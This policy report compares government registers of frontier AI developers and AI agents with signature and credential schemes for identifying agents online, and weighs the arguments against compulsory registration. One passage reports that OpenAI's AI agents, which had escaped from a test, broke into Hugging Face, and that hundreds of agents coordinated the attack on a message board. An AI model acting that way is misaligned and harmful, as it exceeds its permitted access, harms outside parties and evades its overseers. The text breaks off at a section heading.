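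Illinois has copied New York's filing duty and added audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. Large developers must have a disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency from 1 January 2027. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says they go to both the agency and the attorney general.

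The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the annual audit a first. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. Neither New York's act nor California's requires an outsider to check what the company says about itself. The audit is closer to a chemical weapons inspection, although the company chooses and pays the auditor.

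Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. That is probably right for the duties the laws share, because a company that has written one framework can publish it for everyone.

### The European Union and China

The draft AI Act that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly criticised in 2023 would have put details of foundation models in a public database. The final act of 2024 has a milder rule for these models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching the threshold for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The act presumes such a risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and has no revenue test. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk but protect trade secrets.

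The act keeps the public database for a different group, the providers of "high-risk" AI systems. It classifies systems as high-risk mostly by use, so the database covers software that sorts job applicants or marks exams, even if the underlying model is small. McKernon and colleagues describe the database as mainly a contact directory.

The EU amended the act this summer through the Digital Omnibus, which was published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission had wanted to exempt providers from registering a system on the high-risk list of uses if they judged that it posed no significant risk. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* records that negotiators restored mandatory registration in May. Without it, a provider could have stayed out of the database on its own judgement, and officials would have had no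 entry showing that it had made one. The amendment also moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so this part of the register has little record to examine yet.

China's system is the busiest. It covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, so it registers influence more than dangerous capability. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dual filing". Companies file their algorithms with the central internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and providers of generative AI also file with its provincial office. The algorithm filing gives the algorithm's name, its field of use and a self-assessment, and is made within ten days of launch. A company that builds an application on another company's filed model usually needs only a simpler local registration.

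By 28 February 2026, 796 generative AI services had completed a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China and 481 applications had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Eleven months earlier, 346 services had filed, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The regulator names the services, which include DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot. In practice, a company completes the filing, with a security assessment, before it opens a chatbot to the public. The filing is therefore more like a licence than its name suggests, as is "registration" in the Select Agent Program.

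### Six regimes compared

| Regime | Who files | What | When | Public? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million; smaller ones report incidents only | Names, offices, owners, contacts; incident and internal-risk reports | By 1 January 2027, then every two years; incidents within 72 hours | List of filers, frameworks and model reports; not incident reports | $1,000 a day for not filing; $1 million, then $3 million, for other breaches |
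| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million | Incident and internal-risk reports; no registration | Since January 2026; incidents within 15 days | Frameworks and model reports; not incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York | Disclosure statement; incident reports; audits from 2028 | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Frameworks, audit summaries and redacted audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
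| EU, general-purpose models | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | Notification to the Commission | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold | List of models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for sensitive uses | Provider's contact details and facts about the system | Before sale, once the duties start | Mostly; police and migration entries are restricted | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
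| China | Services that can sway public opinion | Name, field of use, self-assessment; security assessment for generative AI | Algorithms within ten days of launch; generative AI before launch | Names of filed services | For algorithms, 100,000 yuan and suspension of updates |

California has a reporting law but no register. New York and Illinois register companies. The EU will list models and systems separately, and China lists services and algorithms. None of them keeps entries nearly as full as the one McKernon and colleagues designed, which would combine a model's size, training data, security and test results in one government file.

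### Firms that everyone already knows

One objection is that the state gains little from a list of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose names and addresses anyone can look up.

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly expected most of the companies that registered to be harmless, and thought this made the registry useful. Once the scrupulous developers have registered, an unregistered developer stands out, and the police have a reason to look at it more closely. The offence of unregistered possession likewise gives them a reason to investigate anyone who holds select agents without registering.

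But someone has to notice when a developer is missing from the list. Under both model-registry proposals, that would have been the customers' job, because using an unregistered model would break the law. New York's act puts no such duty on customers, so if a Manhattan bank buys access to a frontier model from an unregistered developer, only the developer is at fault. China's rules come closer to giving customers this job, because an application built on a filed model has an easier route to compliance, which gives its maker a reason to check that the model is filed.

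Defenders of registration have a better answer for the well-known firms. Everyone knows that OpenAI exists, but few outsiders know which models it is using internally, what its staff think those models could do, or who must respond when something goes wrong. New York will get at least a summary of what the staff think and the names of three contacts. This supports requiring reports more than keeping a list, and California gets most of the same information without a list. New York's list adds a record of ownership, a regular reminder to keep the contacts current, and a simple offence for a company that ignores the law altogether.

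A new company with rich investors and no customers could train a model above 10^26 operations without having to register in New York, because it has no revenue. It would have to publish a basic report on the model and report incidents, but the attorney general's fines apply only to large developers. So the New York list leaves out the kind of developer that officials are least likely to have heard of. The EU's rule would cover that company if it offered the model in Europe, since the duty to notify doesn't depend on sales.

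## The case for identifying AI agents online without a central register

Suppose a small hotel's website gets thousands of requests for room rates in one night, all from software. New York's list of frontier developers won't help the hotel's owner. A list of AI agents would help only if the owner could match the software to an entry, but a registration code is easy to copy, as Arne Ansper warned in Estonia.

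Many engineers want an AI agent to present proof each time it acts, which the website can check immediately. The proof might show which company runs the agent or what a customer has allowed it to do. These engineers mostly don't discuss state registers, and the case for doing without one depends on how much their designs can achieve.

### Signed web requests

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer body, writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its Web Bot Auth working group deals with bots, which are programs that use the web automatically, including AI agents. *WG Action*, the IETF notice announcing the group, lists the reasons for it: websites want to control access, websites and bot operators both want protection from impersonators, and some sites want to treat software and people differently.

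*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains why websites struggle to recognise bots. A bot sends a line of text naming itself, but anyone can copy that text. A site can check the internet address a request comes from, but many bots run on rented cloud computers, so the address may identify only the cloud company. A bot and a site can agree on a password, but a bot that visits a million sites would need a million agreements. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and a working group has adopted their draft.

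The method uses a pair of keys. The operator signs messages with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but making one requires the private key.

Say a travel company runs an AI agent that finds hotel rooms. The company publishes its public key on its own website, at a standard location where other software can find it. When a customer asks for a room in Lisbon, the AI agent sends a hotel's website a request with three extra lines. One gives the travel company's web address, one contains a signature, and one lists what the signature covers, which key to check it with, and when it starts and expires.

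The hotel's server reads the address, downloads the public key from the travel company's site over an encrypted connection, and uses it to check the signature. If the check succeeds, the server can log the request under the travel company's address and save the key for later requests. The hotel and the travel company don't need to know each other or sign up anywhere beforehand. The hotel can let the AI agent in, slow it down or block it, and can apply the same rule when it returns.

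A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key from that web address signed the request, or at least the parts the signature covers. It doesn't prove that the company is honest, that a customer asked for a room or that the AI agent may book one. The travel company may not even exist, since anyone can buy a web address and put a key on it. Meunier and Major acknowledge that operators who misbehave under one address can switch to another. They designed the protocol for honest bots that want websites to recognise them from one visit to the next.

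A hotel owner who wanted to sue would have to trace the web address to a person. The company that sold the address should have the buyer's details, though they may be false. So this scheme also relies on a register, the existing one for web addresses.

The signature may also cover only the two web addresses, and not the page or the content of the request. Someone who got hold of the request for room rates could then attach its signature to a request to cancel a booking, and the signature would pass the check until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and that operators who want a narrower signature include the page and the type of request.

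If a thief steals the private key, the travel company can only take the matching public key off its site and publish a new one. It has no way to warn hotels, so a hotel that saved the old key goes on accepting it until it next checks the site. In the draft's sample key page, saved copies last a day. If the hotel saved the key at 11:59 a.m. and the company removed it at noon, the hotel could keep accepting the thief's requests until 11:59 the next morning.

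At the IETF (2025) meeting in Montréal, some engineers doubted that the group was working on the right problem. Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell asked it to define the problem and the use cases first. Campbell also suggested using mutual TLS, which he thought would take fewer resources. In mutual TLS, both ends of an encrypted connection show a certificate. Jonathan Hoyland warned of impersonation, because anyone can host someone else's public key at an address they control.

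Meunier and Major have since dealt with much of the impersonation risk. Under the September 2026 draft, a website must store each key with the address it came from. Otherwise, an impostor could get the hotel's server to save a key from the impostor's own site, then use that key to sign a request in the travel company's name, and the server would accept it. Meunier and Major also recommend that operators sign the page that lists their keys, to show that they hold the matching private keys.

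The IETF (2026) group was still discussing in the summer how much a website needs to know about a bot. Its July meeting agenda gave 40 minutes each to Meunier and Major's draft and to Rescorla's on anonymous bot authentication, which would presumably let a bot show that it is allowed in without revealing which bot it is. Meunier and Major's draft doesn't cover anonymous bots.

The group's draft is dated 1 September 2026 and lapses on 5 March 2027 unless they renew or finish it. Developers have already implemented it on Cloudflare's platform, and have implemented earlier versions on Apache, a widely used web server.

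### Permission from the principal

The hotel can now tell that the travel company runs the AI agent, but not whether the customer approved a €400 booking. To check that, it needs a delegated credential, a signed statement that a principal has allowed an AI agent to do specific things for a limited time.

Many people give AI agents their own passwords. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warn that this habit has spread quickly and makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what. Companies have a similar habit. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that 45.6% of organisations run AI agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat them as having their own identities.

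The usual alternative is OAuth 2.0, the standard used when an app requests permission to see somebody's calendar. Suppose the customer has an account with the hotel chain. The AI agent sends the customer to the chain's own login page, so it never sees the password. The page shows the AI agent's request, and the customer approves one booking in Lisbon for up to €400. The chain then issues a token, a short signed file that records the customer, the AI agent, the limit and an expiry time. The AI agent presents the token when it books, and the chain's server rejects a room at €450. The customer can later withdraw the permission in their account.

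Plain OAuth permissions are often broad, such as "manage bookings". A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, makes room for details like the price limit.

An ordinary token works for whoever holds it, so a thief could use it until it expires. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. Some servers accept a token until it expires without checking whether the customer has cancelled it, so a short life also makes cancellation take effect sooner. Developers can also tie a token to the AI agent's private key, so a thief would need both. An IETF draft from July 2026 does this with the same signing method that Web Bot Auth uses.

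Identification gets harder when one AI agent passes work to another. The customer's assistant might give the search to a specialist travel AI agent, which gives the payment to a third. No AI agent should pass on more permission than it received, and the hotel should be able to check the chain back to the customer. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles one step well, but that no standard in use lets anyone verify a longer chain.

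Otsuka and colleagues conclude that AI agents need identity systems designed from first principles, because an AI agent has no body, is easy to copy and can respond differently to the same input. Fisher and Galluzzo expect engineers to build on existing standards. They are probably right for one customer with one AI agent, since a one-step token already records who allowed what. Otsuka and colleagues have the better case when AI agents from several companies share a job.

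No credential stops an AI agent from making a bad choice within its limits. Asking the customer to approve each step can fail as a safeguard, because people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this to attacks that send login prompts to a phone until its owner approves one.

### NIST's project

NIST began working on AI agents' identity several months before Warner released the draft bill that would give it that task. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed using commercial products to demonstrate how existing standards such as OAuth apply to AI agents, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They also asked the public basic questions, including what counts as strong authentication for an AI agent and how to limit its permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need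 to do.

The first phase would cover AI agents that companies run on their own systems. It would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, though Booth and colleagues say later phases could include public-facing agents. Starting with internal agents is sensible because a company controls both the agents and the systems they use, but this phase wouldn't yet help the hotel that receives unknown visitors.

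The comment period closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, reports that NIST had received more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration as planned. The latest post in NIST's series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), came out on 27 October.

The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body that maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that people expect finer control than current identity systems can give. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions want records good enough to reconstruct a failure, assign responsibility and separate what a person intended from what the AI agent did. Hadfield and colleagues want much the same from their registry. Without a central register,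 the organisations involved would presumably keep the records themselves, which is cheaper but leaves a victim relying on the other side's files.

Work on identifying programs inside companies is further along. A system called SPIFFE gives each running program a short-lived certificate, and Otsuka and colleagues rate it the most mature option they examined. The certificate identifies the program but doesn't specify what the program is allowed to do. In July another IETF group was working through final comments on a standard format for such credentials.

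### Directories and names

An AI agent may also need to find other agents or tools to work with. Several directories now help with this, and some also vouch for what they list.

The simplest way to identify an AI agent without a central register is the agent card in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google. An operator vouches for its own agent by putting a small file at a standard location on its website, listing what the agent can do and how to log in to it. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a similar card for Web Bot Auth, with a bot's identity, purpose, keys and expected rate of requests.

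The MCP Registry is a central list of tools and data sources rather than of AI agents. Agents can use these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect them. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes how the registry works. A publisher logs in with an account at GitHub, a site where programmers share code. To list a tool under a company's web address, the publisher must also add a code to that address's technical records, which only somebody in control of the address can do. The registry stores descriptions of the tools, while the software itself is kept elsewhere. Its checks make it hard to pose as a company such as Microsoft, but they don't show whether a tool is safe.

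Agent Name Service, a 2025 proposal, borrows from the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use to find each other. Software would look up an AI agent's name and get back its online location and a certificate.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives a company a directory of its own AI agents and the rules on what they may access. The company vouches for the agents, and its administrators can revoke their access. This works well inside one company, but a hotel can't look up a travel company's agent in the travel company's directory.

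No single party maintains NANDA, which began at MIT. Its entries include signed statements about an AI agent, and other software can check those statements. AGNTCY, which Cisco started, spreads copies of its records across many computers and names each record by a fingerprint of its contents, so a changed record gets a different name. Several of Singh's co-authors work at MIT or Cisco, so their comparison isn't entirely disinterested.

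In *Agent Identity Registry System* (2026), Christopher Drake of 1id.com goes much further than any of these, proposing a permanent number for every AI agent. At the two strictest levels, each number requires its own piece of hardware, such as the security chip in a computer. Anyone who wanted a thousand such identities would need a thousand chips, whereas a new web address for Web Bot Auth costs a few dollars. AI agents without special hardware could still join at a lower level and would be labeled as such.

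Competing companies would sign up AI agents, much as they sell web addresses today. But one organisation would keep the whole database, because with two databases the same chip could get two identities. The register would therefore be central and global, though no government would run it.

Drake would let an AI agent register without a human operator, and nobody could cancel an identity. Both choices would trouble Hadfield and colleagues. A victim might learn that the AI agent that cheated them had also cheated three others, and still have nobody to sue. Drake answers that the registry should only record that an AI agent is the same one as before, and that others should decide whom to trust. A bad reputation would be harder to shed than under Web Bot Auth. This is one person's draft, dated 27 October 2026, and no IETF group has adopted it yet.

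### Payments

When an AI agent buys something, somebody usually already knows who the customer is. Banks have to check their customers' identities, so a shop can rely on the bank without a new register.

Two schemes announced in 2025 work this way. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the customer signs a "mandate" that records what the AI agent may buy. The shop and the payment companies can check the mandate, and it serves as evidence if the customer later disputes the charge. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the AI agent signs its requests to the shop, much as in Web Bot Auth. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is also exploring how to issue an AI agent its own login device, tied to its user, but NIST describes that work as early.

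Other firms sell identity checks for AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues mention Vouched's "Know Your Agent", named after the "know your customer" checks that banks make. In July, the IETF (2026) group on OAuth had slides on what AI agents still lack and on lessons from a payment technology called KYAPay.

The camera shop that lost its refund might not need a register of AI agents. If the customer paid by card, the payment already leads to an account whose owner the bank has identified, though the shop would probably still need a court order to get the name. Payment records don't help a forum that an AI agent floods with requests, or a company whose servers it breaks into, because no payment is involved.

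### Who vouches, and for whom

| Scheme | Who vouches | Is the human identified? | How it ends | AI agent without it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Whoever controls the web address | No | Operator removes the key; saved copies work for a while | Website decides | Working-group draft, September 2026 |
| OAuth token | The service, once the principal approves | Yes, to the service | Principal withdraws it, or it expires | May log in with the principal's password | In wide use for one step, not for chains |
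| A2A agent card | The operator, for itself | No | Operator takes the card down | Others may not find it | In use |
| Entra Agent ID | The employer | Only inside the company | Administrators cut it off | Company's systems can refuse it | Commercial product |
| Agent Identity Registry | Companies that check the hardware | Not required | Nobody can cancel the identity | Can join at the lowest level | One person's draft, October 2026 |
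| Payment schemes | Bank or card network | Yes, to the bank | Customer or bank cancels the permission | May use the customer's card number | Announced in 2025 |

The schemes in this table can identify a human only where a service, an employer or a bank already had that person on file. The newer schemes mostly identify software or web addresses. They can help a website set rules for AI agents, but a stranger harmed by an agent would need someone else's records to find a person to sue.

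### AI agents that don't sign

The main weakness of these schemes, as with Hadfield and colleagues' voluntary registry, is that an operator who means harm can stay out. Meunier and Major point out that most web requests have no signature, so a site can't tell from a missing one whether the sender is a machine, a person or somebody with something to hide.

Supporters reply that websites can make access depend on a signature. Meunier and Major's draft lets a site refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signed one, but doesn't require it to. Email is an encouraging precedent. Methods for proving where a message came from were optional for years, until Google and Yahoo began requiring them in 2024 from anyone who sends their users large amounts of mail. No government had to keep a list of senders. Spammers can adopt the methods too, but then a mail company can at least block them by name.

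This reply is weaker for websites than for email, because ordinary people's browsers don't sign their requests either. A hotel that refused all unsigned requests would turn away its human guests, so it would first have to pick out the unsigned software, which is hard when an AI agent imitates a person. Compulsory signatures therefore suit places that people don't use, such as the interfaces that companies build for software. The hotel chain can require a token there, but an AI agent with the customer's password can still get in through the ordinary login page.

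Fisher and Galluzzo think people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure way is also the easy way. Making it easy may do more good than refusing access, at least for honest customers who only want to book a room.

For now, even specialists use blunter methods. In April a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, saw a demonstration of another proposed standard for AI agent identity. According to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), the group also banned bots from its mailing list.

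Small sites would probably leave the checking to a company such as Cloudflare, which can verify signatures for all the websites behind it. This gives operators much more reason to sign, and a forum's volunteers don't have to deal with keys. But a few companies could then decide which AI agents can use much of the web. Anyone with a web address can sign, but a valid signature may not give a new, unrecognised operator any more access than having none. Warner's draft would let a provider appeal when a large platform turns its AI agent away, whereas Web Bot Auth gives operators no similar right.

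## The case against compulsory registration

Web Bot Auth lets each website decide what to do with an AI agent that has no signature, whereas under a compulsory register a government decides for everyone. Civil-liberties groups, trade associations and a few legal scholars object to this kind of compulsion, though most of them haven't written about registers of AI agents. Their arguments mostly concern related laws, especially a New York bill on crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages automatically, such as those search engines use.

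The Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act would ban crawling news sites without revealing who runs the crawler and every use the data might have. New York's legislature passed it in June 2026, and Clark Hill's *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026) predicted that Governor Hochul would not act on it until after the November election. Like a register of AI agents, the bill would force people to identify themselves before their software may act online, though it creates no register.

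### Only the careful would sign up

A person who plans to cheat shops with an AI agent won't register it. Honest operators would spend time and money on registering, while the people the register was aimed at would carry on. Those people wouldn't need a famous company's model either. In June, Matthew Guariglia told a congressional subcommittee that five American companies were working at the frontier of AI, but that models behind the frontier were also "remarkably capable" (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). Guariglia is a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for privacy and free expression online.

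Some dangerous people would register and lie. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) discusses the "straw principal", a real person whose name is on the register although somebody else is responsible. A fraudster could pay a student $50 to be one.

Supporters have a good reply, which is to give the businesses that deal with AI agents a duty too. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes requiring AI agents to register before they take economically significant actions, and requiring businesses and platforms to check that they have. A business that skipped the check might share liability for any harm, and unregistered agents might lose access to banks and card networks. A fraudster using an unregistered agent would then have to find a business willing to risk liability.

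That would probably work for AI agents that buy, sell or borrow, but not for agents that break into servers. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that agents shut out of ordinary finance could turn to cryptocurrency, where nobody checks identity and payments are irreversible.

The objection counts against any register meant to stop criminals, but much less against one meant to keep officials informed about companies like OpenAI, which can't hide.

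### Who can afford to comply

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that certification and continuous audits have high fixed costs, which make it harder for new companies to enter a market. For example, a hypothetical annual certificate costing $200,000 would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in sales, but 10% for a start-up with $2 million. If the start-up gives up, the larger company faces less competition.

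NetChoice (2026), a trade association whose members include some of the largest technology companies, made a similar argument against the crawler bill. Penalties could reach $15,000 a day, and NetChoice expected small firms to suffer most because they can't afford lawyers to interpret an ambiguous law. It also complained that the bill doesn't address AI agents that act on a customer's instructions, leaving it unclear whether the customer or the company had to comply. Large companies have their own reasons to oppose the bill, but NetChoice's point about legal costs is sound.

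The same worry applies to Warner's AI AGENT Act, whose duties are no lighter for small companies. But in return, a start-up's AI agent could use Amazon on the same terms as Amazon's own assistant. For many start-ups, that access would be worth more than the paperwork costs, so this register might weaken the biggest firms.

Lawmakers can avoid most of the problem by exempting small companies, as New York did, though this also exempts a well-funded new company with no sales. The cost argument is therefore about where to set the threshold, and it hardly applies to a register limited to the largest companies.

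Small operators would still be at risk if governments did nothing. EFF also opposes part of the Web Bot Auth group's work, because websites that can identify every bot could admit only those on a preapproved list and charge for a place on it. Researchers, archivists and start-ups that couldn't pay would lose access. MIT Media Lab's *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone* describes the same danger from the logins and paywalls that websites put up against AI companies.

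### Privacy and anonymous speech

EFF's *“Stealth Crawlers” Are Not a Threat to the Open Web* (2026) argues that some valuable work depends on software nobody can identify, and cites two investigations of Amazon. The Markup, a non-profit news site, disguised its crawlers as ordinary Firefox browsers to see the same pages as a shopper, and reported that Amazon ranked its own brands and exclusive products above better-rated competitors in search results. ProPublica used a tool that imitated a customer and found that Amazon steered shoppers towards more expensive products. Amazon could have blocked the journalists if they had announced themselves. Facebook has already shut the accounts of researchers who used automated tools to study misinformation there.

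The Internet Archive's *Don't Kill the Good Bots in the Fight Against Bad Bots* (2026) adds libraries that save copies of disappearing websites. An AI agent could do any of these jobs, so a law requiring every AI agent to carry a traceable code could expose the journalist or archivist using it.

EFF objects most strongly to a provision in the crawler bill that would let news sites get court orders to unmask an operator without evidence of lawbreaking. The summary on the New York State Senate website describes a narrower power, limited to crawlers that damage or burden a news site or cause it economic harm. But NetChoice points out that the bill doesn't define economic harm or require proof of actual injury, so this limit may not protect many people.

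Publishers have a real grievance. According to News/Media Alliance's *New York Passes the “New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act”*, bots often hit local newspapers and broadcasters millions of times a day. EFF accepts that this strains their servers, but blames aggressive crawling, which it says websites can limit by technical means. A website can indeed slow down a crawler without knowing its name. It does need to recognise the crawler when it returns, but a persistent code with no name attached would be enough for that.

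Free-speech objections can influence politicians. On 20 November, Hochul vetoed a different bill, which would have made generative AI platforms warn users that answers may be inaccurate. Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that Hochul thought the bill might conflict with federal free-speech protections because it also covered artistic work. The veto is only a loose precedent for registration, because a company that files its address with a regulator doesn't have to tell its users anything.

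#### What the state or a thief could learn

Guariglia told Congress that people's privacy used to depend on the many hours of work it took to track one person. AI can now combine phone locations, web visits and social media posts to work out, for example, which mosque somebody attends. Guariglia was discussing government surveillance in general, but a register that links each AI agent to a person would add to this data. If someone's agent renewed prescriptions, booked a lawyer and donated to a campaign, a single code could connect all three.

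It is unclear how far Warner's bill would go in this direction. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the bill would make providers link each AI agent to its human operator's identity. The registration clause in the U.S. Senate draft doesn't require that. But the FTC would have to ensure that platforms can verify any request made on a user's behalf, which may well require the same link.

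A central list would also attract thieves, a risk that Hadfield and colleagues accept, and Cybernetica had a related worry about Estonia's codes.

China has built a national identity service, described by He and colleagues, to try to meet this objection. The Ministry of Public Security knows who a person is but not which AI agents belong to them. The State Information Center knows which AI agent goes with which coded reference but not whose reference it is. Shops and platforms have access to neither record. To link an AI agent to a named person, a thief would have to break into both agencies, and an investigator would have to compel both to disclose their data, which would leave a record at each.

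The separation is organisational and is not enforced mathematically. He and his colleagues admit that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone. Several of them work for bodies that run the system, which was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. Their paper has no measurements of how it performs. The design addresses the fear of theft well, but it does little for a dissident, whose greater worry is the state.

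DiResta, in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, thinks the spread of AI agents will eventually force people to check that an accountable person is somewhere in the chain. *Private Again* (2026) considers the opposite possibility. A shopper who buys through an AI agent can become anonymous again, which prevents sellers from discriminating but also hides fraud. Insurance or a common fund might then compensate victims without anyone tracing the culprit, who would have little reason to stop.

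These objections apply to registers of individuals and their AI agents, but a list of frontier developers with three contacts for each reveals almost nothing about private life.

### Copies that nobody can count

Unlike a laboratory that gives away its only vial, a developer who publishes a model still has it, and so does everyone who downloads the file. Nobody can recall those copies, and an official who inspects one computer learns nothing about whether others have a copy. Developers release open models so that people can copy them freely, which means they couldn't keep a list of holders even if they wanted to.

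AI agents are even harder to register. Hadfield and colleagues point out that people can clone an AI agent, split it into different versions or merge it with another. They add that an identifier would have to work for an agent that lasts 20 milliseconds and for one that lasts 20 years.

Blycha and colleagues reply that a register doesn't need to find the copies. A bank or platform has no record against which to check an unregistered copy's credentials, so it refuses the copy. As more organisations check, the copy has fewer places to get money or computing power. They concede that the benefit depends on the share of AI agents on the register, and that this share falls while people deploy agents without registering them. They want registration from the outset, but people already use AI agents in large numbers, and an agent registered late has no record of who authorised its earlier actions.

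Bacteria multiply too, which complicates the comparison with vials. American officials mostly control the people who work with plague and the rooms where they do it, and they could treat AI in a similar way by registering the companies that train frontier models. Because a data centre can't be copied like a file, the ease of copying models is a weak argument against registering developers, though it is a strong one against registering everyone who holds a model.

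### The laws that already exist

Courts and regulators are already acting on AI without a register. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely connected two Munich publishers with scams. The Regional Court of Munich treated the summaries as Google's own content and temporarily banned the company from spreading the claims (Moody, 2026). Richard Nevinson of the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said of AI agents that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Theft law also still applies to a person who uses an AI agent to steal.

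The attack on Hugging Face seems to support this view. The company announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its own AI agents were responsible, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. But the public learned whom to blame that quickly partly because OpenAI was willing to say so. Computer-crime offences also usually require intent, so they apply more easily to a hacker who sends an AI agent into a server than to a company whose AI agents escaped from a test.

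The best reply to the argument from existing law comes from He and colleagues, who point out that an observer can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have nobody to sue. The Munich court didn't have to identify the operator, because it was Google. The argument is therefore strong against registering well-known companies just so that victims can sue them, but weak when the operator is unknown.

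Registration wouldn't close another gap in existing law. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The user, the provider and the hotel are all known, but it is unclear which of them should bear the loss, since the rules on unauthorised payments fit only in part and Warner's bill doesn't settle the question. Lawmakers who care most about compensation might do better to start with a rule on who bears such losses.

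### Whether the AI AGENT Act could work

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that the technology exists to enforce Warner's draft, though she supports its aim of giving users AI agents that are loyal to them. The FTC would need reliable records of what an agent did and why, and an agent's own explanation of its reasoning isn't reliable enough. When several agents work together, investigators may not be able to tell which of them caused a bad result.

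The draft calls only for records of actions, which are much easier to keep. But a log of actions often won't show whether an AI agent was loyal. If the agent picks a more expensive kettle, it may have misjudged the user's taste or favoured a seller, and the log would look the same either way. The draft gives NIST 180 days to find or write standards for such records, among other things, which seems short given how slowly NIST's existing project on AI agents' identity has moved.

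Goodman also worries about making the FTC the registrar. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. A president could now pressure the FTC to remove a provider he disliked from the register, and large platforms could then refuse that provider's AI agents. This is an objection to one design, since Congress could give the register to someone else. Goodman thinks a law can require the missing technology before engineers can build it, if public institutions are strong enough to push them to develop it.

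### Points in dispute

Supporters of registers for AI agents, supporters of registers for frontier developers, engineers who prefer signatures, and opponents of compulsion disagree partly about values, such as how much anonymity is worth. They also disagree about facts:

- Who complies? Supporters of registers expect counterparties to turn away unregistered AI agents, or unregistered developers to stand out. The engineers expect honest operators to sign in return for access. Opponents expect the careful to register and the dangerous to stay away.
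- Can governments hold one another to what they declare? A national list of developers misses those in other countries, so its supporters eventually need foreign governments to report honestly. Signatures work across borders without any such promise. He and colleagues expect identity systems to split where one country doesn't trust another's legal process.
- Are the entries true, and do they help after something goes wrong? Supporters of registers need both. The engineers would rather check a fresh signature than an old entry, and opponents think investigators usually find the culprit in other ways.
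- What do people give up? Opponents expect lost competition, research and journalism, while supporters think exemptions and sealed records can keep the losses small. The engineers face the same question if websites start to admit only approved bots.
- What is one thing to register? It could be a company, a model, an AI agent or each running copy. More than 1,200 AI agents used the message board on which the Hugging Face attackers coordinated, and about 700 carried out the attack. A register of companies would have one entry for all of them, and a register of AI agents might have 1,200.

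## Who registers and who does not

Officials in the Select Agent Program inspect registered laboratories and know them well, but they usually learn about unregistered ones by accident. This makes it hard to tell from the program's record, the obvious place to check, whether dangerous people stay off a register.

### Laboratories on the register

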